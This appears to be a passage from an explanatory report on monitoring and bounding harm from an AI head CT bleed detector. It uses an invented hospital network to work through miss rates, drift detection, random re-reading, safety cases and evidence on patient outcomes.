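| Misses per scan | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Tool B misses five times as many bleeds per scan, but someone who saw only the reports would think the tools were equally good. If they also knew the number of scans, they would think Tool B was ten times better.

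According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, staff may not report an event because they don't connect it with a device, don't know how to report it, or work where people don't usually report. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a triage tool useless may simply ignore it. They compare the problem to crime statistics, which count arrests but not undiscovered crimes.

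A reporting system built around individual patients can also miss some failures. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, which the patient turns out not to have. The device's estimate may still be correct, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong, and no single patient's case would reveal this.

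### Misses that leave no record

After a miss, the patient goes home with a report that lists no bleed, and doctors rarely rescan someone they believe to be healthy.

In the invented network, both readers miss the bleeds of ten patients a year. Six of these patients have headaches that clear up within days, so they have no reason to return. The other four become seriously ill, and we assume that three of them return for another scan. It shows a bleed, but the doctor may assume that the bleeding began after the first scan, and staff would have to reopen that scan to discover the miss. If they do this for one of the three patients, and report half of the misses they discover, the network will file one report every two years, during which both readers will miss 20 bleeds. Staff might also attribute the miss entirely to the radiologist who signed the scan report, and never check what the tool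 did.

Babic and colleagues describe a false-negative heart test that was discovered only because the patient later had serious chest pain and another scan. The manufacturer blamed a mistake by one of its analysts. If the pain had not returned, the first result would probably have stayed in the record as correct.

*Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* gives a small example from head CT. Researchers ran a bleed detector on 2,916 scans that radiologists had already reported, and it flagged 20 whose reports listed no bleed. Sixteen were false alarms, expected blood after surgery, or bleeds described in a separate report, and the other four were unreported bleeds. Later scans of two of these four patients showed that the blood had gone, and the other two patients had no later scans. A search for patients who returned with a worse bleed would have missed all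 four, so an estimate of P2 based on such a search would probably be too high.

### Re-reading a random sample

The network can look for misses directly by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the about 95,000 scans a year that the original reports called clear. It can find flags that radiologists dismissed by comparing the tool's output with the reports, so the random sample is mainly for finding bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

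Suppose radiologists re-read 3,000 of the scans and find no missed bleeds. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 95 missed bleeds a year. This result is reassuring only if the concern was that the system might be missing hundreds a year.

If just ten of the 95,000 scans contain a missed bleed, the sample will probably include none of them. When radiologists re-read a share q of the scans, the chance that all ten bleeds fall outside the sample is about (1 − q)^10. For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

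(1 − q)^10 = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

That is about 24,600 scans, or 2,050 hours of work at five minutes a scan. The task is much easier if the problem is larger. The table uses the three figures for double misses from the network's earlier estimates:

| Bleeds missed by both readers in a year | Chance that 3,000 re-read scans include at least one | Scans needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
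| 10 (independent errors) | 27% | 24,600 |
| 37 (same bleeds hard for both) | 69% | 7,400 |
| 50 (radiologists miss 20% of unflagged bleeds) | 80% | 5,500 |

A sample of 3,000 therefore has a good chance of including a missed bleed if radiologists have begun to rely too heavily on the tool. One missed bleed wouldn't show whether there were ten double misses or 50, but four or five would be a strong reason to investigate.

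The calculation assumes that the second radiologist finds every bleed in the sample. If these bleeds are faint and the radiologist finds only 80% of them, the network has to re-read about 30,700 scans to have the same 95% chance.

The network could reduce the work by concentrating on patients at higher risk. Suppose six of the ten missed bleeds are in the 19,000 clear scans from patients who have fallen or take blood thinners. Re-reading about 7,500 of those scans gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. But this would not find the other four bleeds, which are outside that group, so the network should still re-read some scans at random.

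The British audit, *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, shows that a company can run such a check as part of its normal work. Thirty experienced radiologists reviewed 1,315 scans drawn at random from 27,432. The tool had called 1,150 of the reviewed scans clear, but 16 of those, or 1 in 72, contained a bleed. This rate covers only the tool's misses. The company followed up disagreements between the auditors and the original radiologists separately, and the published results don't include that follow-up. The auditors also saw the tool's output and the original report before giving their verdict, which could have influenced them. In the invented network, the second reader should give a verdict without seeing either.

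Random re-reading matters more when software signs off scans without a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals would lose their usual audits of disagreements, because they would have no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI labels normal, and doubt that incident reporting would be enough. UK rules currently require a person to sign every report.

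If the invented tool signed off its 85,750 unflagged scans, 250 would contain a bleed. Re-reading about 1,000 of these scans would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one bleed. The check requires fewer re-reads than in the original network only because the service misses 25 times as many bleeds.

### Monitoring for drift

A yearly sample may not reveal a fault until long after it begins. Suppose the invented tool's miss rate rises from 5% to 15%. The network sees about 1,250 bleeds in 13 weeks, so the tool would miss about 188 instead of 63, an increase of 125. Radiologists would also miss five of those 125 if their miss rate for them is 4%, or 25 if it is 20%. Since 1 in 10 patients whose bleeds are missed by both the tool and the radiologist dies or is permanently disabled, the fault would cause about 0.5 to 2.5 extra catastrophic outcomes. Radiologists would catch the rest of the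 125 bleeds, but some of those patients would get their reports late.

Drift monitoring means checking for changes in the data or in the tool's behaviour while the tool is in use. It can begin with the scans. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests recording the normal characteristics of a hospital's images when it accepts a tool, then watching for changes in equipment, protocols and patients. The network could count the scans the tool receives from each scanner and in each series. If someone renamed a protocol and the tool started to receive images processed to show bone, the counts would change the same day, before anyone knew whether the tool had missed a bleed.

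Rarer or subtler changes are harder to find. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods of detecting changes in medical images, including the appearance of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their success depended heavily on the number of images and on the patients' features. The model's performance was also a poor guide to whether its input data had changed. A hospital that waits for accuracy to fall can therefore miss an important change in its patients. But a change in the data may not make the tool worse, so after an alert the hospital should test the tool rather than automatically switch it off.

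Another approach is to watch the outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on chest X-ray tools, used a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. In a simple version for the head CT tool, the network would update a running total S each week:

S = the larger of 0 and (last week's S + expected flags − actual flags − allowance)

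The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in S, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit. FAMOS also adjusted its charts for patients' age and sex, because older patients normally have more findings.

This chart would be slow to reveal the invented fault. The tool normally flags about 274 scans a week, and most are false alarms. The fault removes fewer than 10 correct flags a week, while chance often moves the total by 15 or more. Over 13 weeks, the shortfall adds up to 125 flags, which is only slightly more than chance could plausibly produce.

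The network would do much better by comparing the tool's output with the radiologists' reports. The radiology societies note that hospitals can't calculate sensitivity in real time and suggest using the final report as a substitute for the true diagnosis. In a normal week, radiologists find between four and five bleeds that the tool didn't flag. After the fault begins, they find about 14. If the network investigates whenever the weekly count reaches 12, it can expect a false alarm about once in six years and has a 73% chance of catching the fault in its first full week.

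This comparison can make the tool appear to improve when patients are in more danger. If radiologists start to trust the tool too much and miss more unflagged bleeds, the count goes down. If nobody read the unflagged scans, the count would be zero. The network therefore still needs its random sample, even if the weekly numbers look good.

For some diseases, even a careful report is a poor substitute for the true diagnosis. A radiologist can usually see a large brain bleed within minutes, but doctors may take months to confirm that a small lung nodule is cancer. A monitor that waits for confirmed diagnoses would measure how the tool worked months ago. If it counted only the diagnoses already confirmed, it might overrepresent patients who became ill quickly.

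Other models can provide an earlier warning. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several models assess how far to trust a bleed detector's answer on each scan. They tested it on 2,919 scans. They say that radiology AI often has no monitoring after installation. Their system needs no access to the detector's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product. But the monitoring models, like any second model, may do poorly on the same faint bleeds as the detector.

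### Harm before detection

Medical laboratories have studied a similar problem for longer. A laboratory checks that a blood analyser works by regularly testing a control sample whose correct result it knows. If the analyser develops a fault between checks, wrong results go out to patients until a check reveals the fault. According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, laboratories long used rules of thumb, such as once a day or once a shift, to decide how often to check.

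In 2008, Curt Parvin introduced a model that estimates how many additional wrong results a laboratory will issue before it finds a fault. A check that almost always detects a fault can still allow a lot of harm if the laboratory rarely performs it. In *Patient risk*, Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams compare a laboratory that tests 50 patient samples between checks with one that tests 300. The same fault could affect six times as many patients at the second laboratory. The mathematics was too difficult for most laboratories, and they made little use of the model until other researchers began turning it into charts in 2016.

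A simplified version for the head CT network is:

extra misses = r × M × (1/p − 1/2)

Here r is the increase in the miss rate, M is the number of bleeds between checks, and p is the probability that a check detects the fault. A fault that begins at a random moment lasts half an interval on average before the first check. Each check that fails to detect it adds another full interval.

The network's equivalent of a control sample could be 200 stored scans with known bleeds, which it runs through the tool again. If the tool normally misses 10 and now misses 30, staff can hardly overlook the change, so p is close to 1:

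| Time between checks | Extra misses on average | Extra misses if the fault begins just after a check |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| One week | 5 | 10 |
| 13 weeks | 63 | 125 |

If a weekly check detected the fault only half the time, the average would rise from 5 to 14. A weak check can still be worthwhile if it is easy to repeat often. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA information about changes in their devices' performance every three months. That interval may be reasonable for a regulator, but a hospital should check its own tool more often.

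Unlike a laboratory control sample, which goes through the whole analyser, stored scans bypass the hospital's scanners. The network therefore still needs its weekly comparison with radiologists' reports to catch problems with a new scanner.

Frequent checks also make it easier to help patients after a fault is found. The network should re-read the unflagged scans taken since the tool last passed a check. Weekly checks would leave about 1,650 scans to re-read, which a few radiologists could do within days. Quarterly checks could leave more than 21,000, and some of those patients would have gone home three months earlier.

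### Reviewing individual cases

Monitoring may reveal that the tool is missing more bleeds, but staff still have to find out why. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they discuss deaths and complications and look for ways to prevent similar ones. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for failures involving clinical AI, including near-misses. A clinician records what happened, investigators preserve the evidence, and a group from several professions reviews the case without assigning personal blame. The group gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

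Mui and colleagues divide each case into four parts. For the invented man of seventy who died after a missed bleed, the review might produce this:

| Part | What it covers | The man of seventy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | A thin bleed at the edge of the brain, scanned on a busy shift |
| Mechanism | How the AI, or work that relied on it, created a risk | The tool gave no flag; a tired radiologist read the scan late and missed the bleed |
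| Clinical pathway | How care changed | The doctor sent him home and told him to keep taking his blood thinner |
| Corrective action | What the hospital will change | A second radiologist reads clear scans from patients who take blood thinners and have hit their heads |

To fill in the second row, the reviewers need to know which version of the software ran, which images it received, what score it gave, and when the radiologist opened the scan. These records can be lost quickly. The FAMOS project kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and researchers extracted one site's data too late to do part of the analysis. If the invented network also deleted its records after 30 days, it could not properly investigate the case of a patient who returned after six weeks. Mui and colleagues would still review such a case and treat the missing records as a problem to fix.

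There is little evidence yet on how well these reviews work. Mui and colleagues tried their classification scheme on five illustrative cases, mostly about drugs and none about imaging. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials suggest they were two of the paper's authors, who would probably understand the scheme already. Reviewers new to it might agree less often, particularly on whether the tool or the workload was the main reason for a missed bleed.

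The meetings also depend on somebody finding the cases. The invented network may discover only one double miss a year, but it has about 20 near-misses a month in which the radiologist finds a bleed the tool didn't flag. Staff could record the type of bleed, the scanner and the delay for all of them, and choose two or three for a full review. If several came from the same scanner in one month, that would be a good reason to test its images, even if every patient had recovered.

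## How far total harm can be bounded

Before relying on a tool, a network's managers may want to know the most harm it could do in a year. For one failure mode, the expected number of deaths and permanent disabilities is:

H = N × p × (1 − d) × h

N is the number of eligible cases, here the bleeds that the network scans in a year. The AI misses a share p of them, and somebody catches a share d of those misses before they do harm. P2, written here as h, is the chance that an uncaught miss ends in death or permanent disability. If radiologists in the invented head CT network miss 20% of the bleeds that the tool doesn't flag, 1 − d is 0.20 and H is 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.1, or five deaths or permanent disabilities a year.

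Five is only an estimate. To get a bound, the network replaces each factor with the worst value that its evidence still allows:

| Factor | Evidence (invented) | Estimate | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, bleeds a year | Count of scans | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| p, share the AI misses | 25 of 500 test bleeds | 5% | At most 7% |
| 1 − d, share of those that the radiologist also misses | 50 of 250 AI misses | 20% | At most 25% |
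| h, share of double misses that end in death or permanent disability | 8 of 80 patients | 10% | At most 17% |
| **H, deaths and permanent disabilities a year** | | **5** | **15** |

The bound is three times the estimate, although none of the three limits looks extreme by itself. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The bound also applies to the yearly average. If that average were 15, about one year in eight would have 20 or more.

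### What the evidence has to cover

The limit on p holds only if the bleeds in the test set resemble those in the scans the network is used on. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 machines in the UK, found that image processing, dose and software versions differed between sites and over time. The audit didn't measure how AI performed on these machines, but it warned that a product's training images are likely to be older than a hospital's current ones and may look different.

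The network has to measure d on the AI's own misses. If it used the radiologists' overall detection rate of 96% instead, its estimate would drop from five a year to one. If it had no measurement, it would have to assume d was zero to be safe, and the estimate would rise to 25.

Srivastava lists conditions for entering a catch rate in the formula as (1 − d). One is that a caught failure does no harm, so a bleed that the radiologist finds too late doesn't count as caught. Another is that the failures that get through are as dangerous as the ones people catch. If radiologists mostly catch harmless bleeds, the formula understates the harm. The network can avoid this problem by measuring h on patients whose bleeds both readers missed, as in the table.

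These factors can also move in opposite directions. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can improve on average yet work less well with clinicians. Suppose a new version of the head CT tool misses 150 bleeds a year instead of 250, but the ones it misses are so faint that radiologists miss 40% of them too. The number of bleeds missed by both would rise from 50 to 60 a year.

Adding another safeguard may not lower the bound. Suppose the network adds a second model that misses 30% of the bleeds the first model misses. If its errors were independent of the radiologists' errors, both would miss 6% of the first model's misses, or 15 bleeds a year. But the second model could also miss every bleed that the radiologists miss. When independence is unproven, Srivastava's rule is to use the smaller of the two failure rates, here the radiologists' 20%, which leaves the bound at 50 bleeds a year. The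 network can claim a lower number only after it has tested the safeguards together on the same cases.

### Adding up the failure modes

Each failure mode needs its own term:

Total ≤ (N₁ × p₁ × (1 − d₁) × h₁) + (N₂ × p₂ × (1 − d₂) × h₂) + …

The terms are averages, so the network can add them even if the failures are linked. If two terms count the same patient, the total is too high, which is safe for an upper bound. A bigger problem is that with 20 limits, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be much higher than 5%. To keep that overall chance to 5%, the network would need 99.75% confidence in each limit. Showing a miss rate below 5% would then take 117 bleeds without a miss instead of 59.

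Some harm involves no error by the tool. For example, a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked artery may wait behind patients whose scans the tool has correctly flagged for bleeding. Srivastava treats such harm from intended behaviour, like misuse, separately because neither has a failure rate to put into the formula.

The sum leaves out any failure mode that nobody listed, which is the same as counting its harm as zero. For example, the two antibiotic teams' combined list missed an estimated 64 failures, so a sum over that list would have left them out too. Srivastava's answer is to record a risk as unresolved, never as zero, when nobody can bound it.

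The network can rely less on the list of worst cases by measuring results directly. If it re-reads 3,000 clear scans and finds no missed bleed, it can put an upper limit of 95 a year on missed bleeds from all causes, listed or not. But that limit applies only to that year's scanners, software and staff.

### Fifty networks, one version

Expected harm grows in proportion to the number of cases the tool reads. If the tool catches all ten posterior fossa bleeds in a test, its miss rate for them could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, it would miss 26 bleeds a year in a network that sees 100, and 1,300 a year across fifty such networks using the same version. If radiologists also missed 20% of those, 260 patients would wrongly get a clear report, and about 26 of them would die or be permanently disabled.

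The risk to each patient is the same whether one hospital network uses the tool or fifty do, but evidence that was barely adequate for one is much too weak for fifty. To keep the limit at 26 AI misses across all fifty, somebody would have to test the tool on 575 posterior fossa bleeds without a miss. The fifty networks together see that many in six weeks, so wide use also makes better evidence possible if hospitals share their results.

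A single hospital may see too few errors to recognise a pattern. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (Lipskiy and Flowerday, 2026) describes how one flawed model, threshold change or update can cause the same error at many sites at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. One of its two cases is a model that predicts sepsis. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, more than half of US hospitals had the model, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

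An error affecting QRISK2, an English calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, shows how long a shared fault can last. QRISK2 isn't modern AI, but it reached patients in a similar way, through SystmOne, a records system that many general practices shared. In April 2016 the supplier, TPP, found that SystmOne was passing some medical history to the calculator incorrectly. Scores might have been wrong since 2009, according to an NHS briefing reproduced by Pulse, a magazine for GPs. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* gives TPP's estimate of 260,000 to 270,000 affected patients in 2,600 practices. That is about 100 patients per practice over seven years, or roughly one a month, which no single practice was likely to notice.

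The MHRA (2016), Britain's device regulator, reported that scores had been too high for some patients and too low for others, and judged the overall risk to be low. TPP fixed the error in June 2016. Practices still had to review their patients, for which TPP paid them £6.50 per patient, and NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) set a deadline of the end of October 2017. Most of these patients could still benefit from a corrected score, because heart disease usually develops over years. If a bleed detector had a fault for seven years, it would be too late to help almost all of the affected patients by the time someone found it.

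Updates to other equipment can also cause shared failures. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI tool recalled about three times as many women after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. The tool needed a separate threshold for each software version. These errors were false alarms, but an upgrade could also lower a tool's scores and cause misses. It is hard to predict whether an update will help or harm a given tool. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, one update to an ultrasound system improved two models for breast lesions but lowered a third model's AUC from 0.894 to 0.847.

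An average hides this kind of event. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes the head CT tool miss half of all bleeds for a month at all fifty networks. That would cause about 190 extra deaths and permanent disabilities, but at a 1% chance it adds only about two a year to an expected total of 250. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate stress scenario, which describes a severe but plausible event without giving it a probability and is used to test whether the organisation could cope. In this example, the networks would have more than 350,000 unflagged scans to re-read at the same time.

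### Measures that cap harm

The surest way to cap total harm is to limit the number of patients. If the network uses the tool on only 1,000 scans, about 50 will show a bleed. Even if the tool and the radiologist missed all 50, about five patients would die or be permanently disabled. This cap holds without any evidence on p or d. It also limits the harm from failures that nobody listed, since they can reach only those 1,000 patients and anyone waiting behind them in the queue. However, as Srivastava points out, the limit doesn't make those 1,000 patients any safer. If the tool is good, the other 99% of patients also go without it.

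Staged release starts with very few patients, or none. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 NHS sites without letting it influence care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that this second step revealed a distribution shift and a need to recalibrate the threshold, so the team found the problem without it affecting any patient's care.

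Updates can also go out in stages. If an update raises the head CT tool's miss rate from 5% to 15%, using it for four weeks at all fifty networks would lead to about 38 extra deaths and permanent disabilities, compared with about one if only one network used it. The AI's misses at that network would rise from about 19 to 58 over the four weeks, which staff could hardly overlook. Lipskiy and Flowerday suggest choosing a few well-equipped hospitals as sentinel sites that review cases closely, and planning in advance how to return to the old version.

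But delaying a good update also leads to deaths. If the update would have cut the miss rate from 5% to 3%, a four-week wait at the other 49 networks would lead to about eight deaths or permanent disabilities. On these figures, staging the release saves lives only if more than about one update in six is as bad as the faulty one. The manufacturer can lower the chance of releasing a faulty update by first running each one on stored scans, which takes a night. Four weeks at one network would also include only about eight posterior fossa bleeds, too few to reveal a modest fault in detecting them.

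The network could also add a check that doesn't depend on the AI by repeating the scan a few hours later for the 19,000 patients a year who have a clear report but have fallen or take blood thinners. If 30 of the 50 double misses are in this group, the repeat scans could catch most of those 30, whatever caused the original miss. This would take about 630 scans for each missed bleed in the group, expose every rescanned patient to extra radiation, and increase the scanners' workload by 19%. As with random re-reading, the second reader should not see the tool's output.

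The network can also restrict the tool to uses where a late correction still helps, which lowers h. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls the remaining opportunity for correction the recovery margin. The paper is about AI that manages care over long periods, but the idea also applies to diagnosis. The margin has a biological part (whether treatment can still work), an operational part (whether staff can reach and treat the patient in time) and an epistemic part (whether anyone has enough reliable information to notice the mistake). Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. The patients with wrong heart-risk scores had years of biological margin, but for seven years nobody had the information to use it.

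A patient with an epidural bleed may have only hours. A strict rule would therefore keep AI out of emergencies, where flagging a bleed quickly can do the most good. A milder rule would allow the head CT tool only when a radiologist can read every scan within an hour. Amoei and colleagues suggest restricting AI to the kinds of cases where it and clinicians rarely fail together. That works if the problem is a particular scanner, but not for posterior fossa bleeds, because nobody knows where a bleed is until someone has read the scan.

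### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use as intended in a defined environment, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Its value lies partly in making assumptions visible, so that others can challenge them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes several kinds of claim, three of which could apply to the head CT tool:

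| Kind of claim | Example for the invented network | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Listed failures cause an average of at most 15 deaths and permanent disabilities a year | Limits on p, d and h for every listed failure |
| Comparative | Radiologists with the tool miss no more bleeds than radiologists without it | A test of both ways of working on similar cases |
| Guideline | The manufacturer followed ISO 14971 | Records of the process |

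The guideline claim is the easiest to check but the least informative about total harm, since ISO 14971 doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. The threshold claim is reasonable if it names the software version, the scanners, the patients and the radiologists' role. Without the word "listed", it would go beyond the evidence. For instance, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, built their assurance of a sepsis treatment adviser around four clinical hazards. Such work can support claims about those four hazards, but the total harm from the whole system remains unknown.

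Safety cases can also focus too much on the software. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that existing templates help to show that the AI itself is trustworthy but don't fully cover how clinicians interact with it. For the head CT tool, that interaction determines d, which can raise the harm from one death or disability a year to five. A safety case that proved p to three decimal places but only assumed a value for d would leave that difference unexamined.

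### Care without AI

Hospitals have never had to prove such a bound for their radiologists. This is the best reply to a demand that AI should have one. Amoei and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors leave 795,000 people a year in the United States dead or permanently disabled. In the invented network, radiologists without the tool miss 200 bleeds a year, which leads to about 20 deaths and permanent disabilities. If, as before, radiologists with the tool miss 1% of flagged bleeds and 20% of unflagged ones, the totals compare like this:

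| Bleeds a year (invented) | Missed without the tool | Missed with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,750 flagged | 190 | 48 | 142 fewer |
| 250 unflagged | 10 | 50 | 40 more |
| **5,000 in total** | **200** | **98** | **102 fewer** |

A hospital that rejected this tool for lack of a proven bound would be accepting about ten extra deaths and permanent disabilities a year. This argument is weaker for sudden, shared failures. A hospital can predict its radiologists' misses from years of records, and hundreds of radiologists are unlikely to get much worse in the same week. A faulty update can make a tool much worse overnight. The tool may therefore be better than the radiologists on average but worse in a stress scenario, and a hospital should compare them on both.

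The table also raises a question of fairness, because the 40 patients with new misses are different people from the 142 whose bleeds the tool helps to find. One defence is that nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Before the scan, every patient with a bleed has a 4% chance of a miss without the tool and a 2% chance with it, so each has reason to prefer the tool. Medicine accepts many drugs on similar grounds, although they seriously harm a few of the people who take them.

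That defence fails if the new misses fall on a recognisable group. If the tool misses 26% of posterior fossa bleeds, these patients have about a 6% chance of a miss with the tool, compared with 4% without it. They would be paying for everyone else's benefit. At the miss rates in the example, the tool makes a group worse off when it misses more than about 16% of that group's bleeds:

0.20 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.04, so p ≈ 16%

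To rule this out with 95% confidence, the network would have to detect 18 posterior fossa bleeds without a miss, and the existing test had ten. Comparative claims can therefore be much easier to support than absolute ones. A hospital could reasonably require this check for every group whose bleeds are especially dangerous.

Even if the trade is fair, the hospital still has reason to look for a better one. It might prevent many of the 40 new misses while keeping most of the benefit for the 142, for example by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's. European device law supports this too, because it requires reducing risks as far as possible.

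### Evidence on patient outcomes

For real devices, there is rarely enough evidence to fill in a table like this. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial of any kind. The search relied on public registries, so it may have missed unregistered or unpublished studies. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier count that used a different method, found only six randomised trials reported for 691 devices.

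The best large studies mostly measure detection. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German radiologists screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. This is encouraging evidence that AI can improve care. But the radiologists chose when to use AI, which could have affected the comparison, and the study didn't show whether finding more cancers saved lives.

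The review of 1,357 devices proposes that manufacturers run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. Such trials would be a great improvement, but they are too small to measure rare catastrophes. In the invented network, missed bleeds lead to about 20 deaths and permanent disabilities per 100,000 scans without the tool and about 10 with it. In a trial of 2,000 patients, there would probably be none in either group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 470,000 scans, which would take one network nearly five years or fifty networks five weeks. Trials of that size are possible in screening. The University of Glasgow describes a UK trial of several breast-screening tools, due to start in autumn 2025, that will include 660,000 women.
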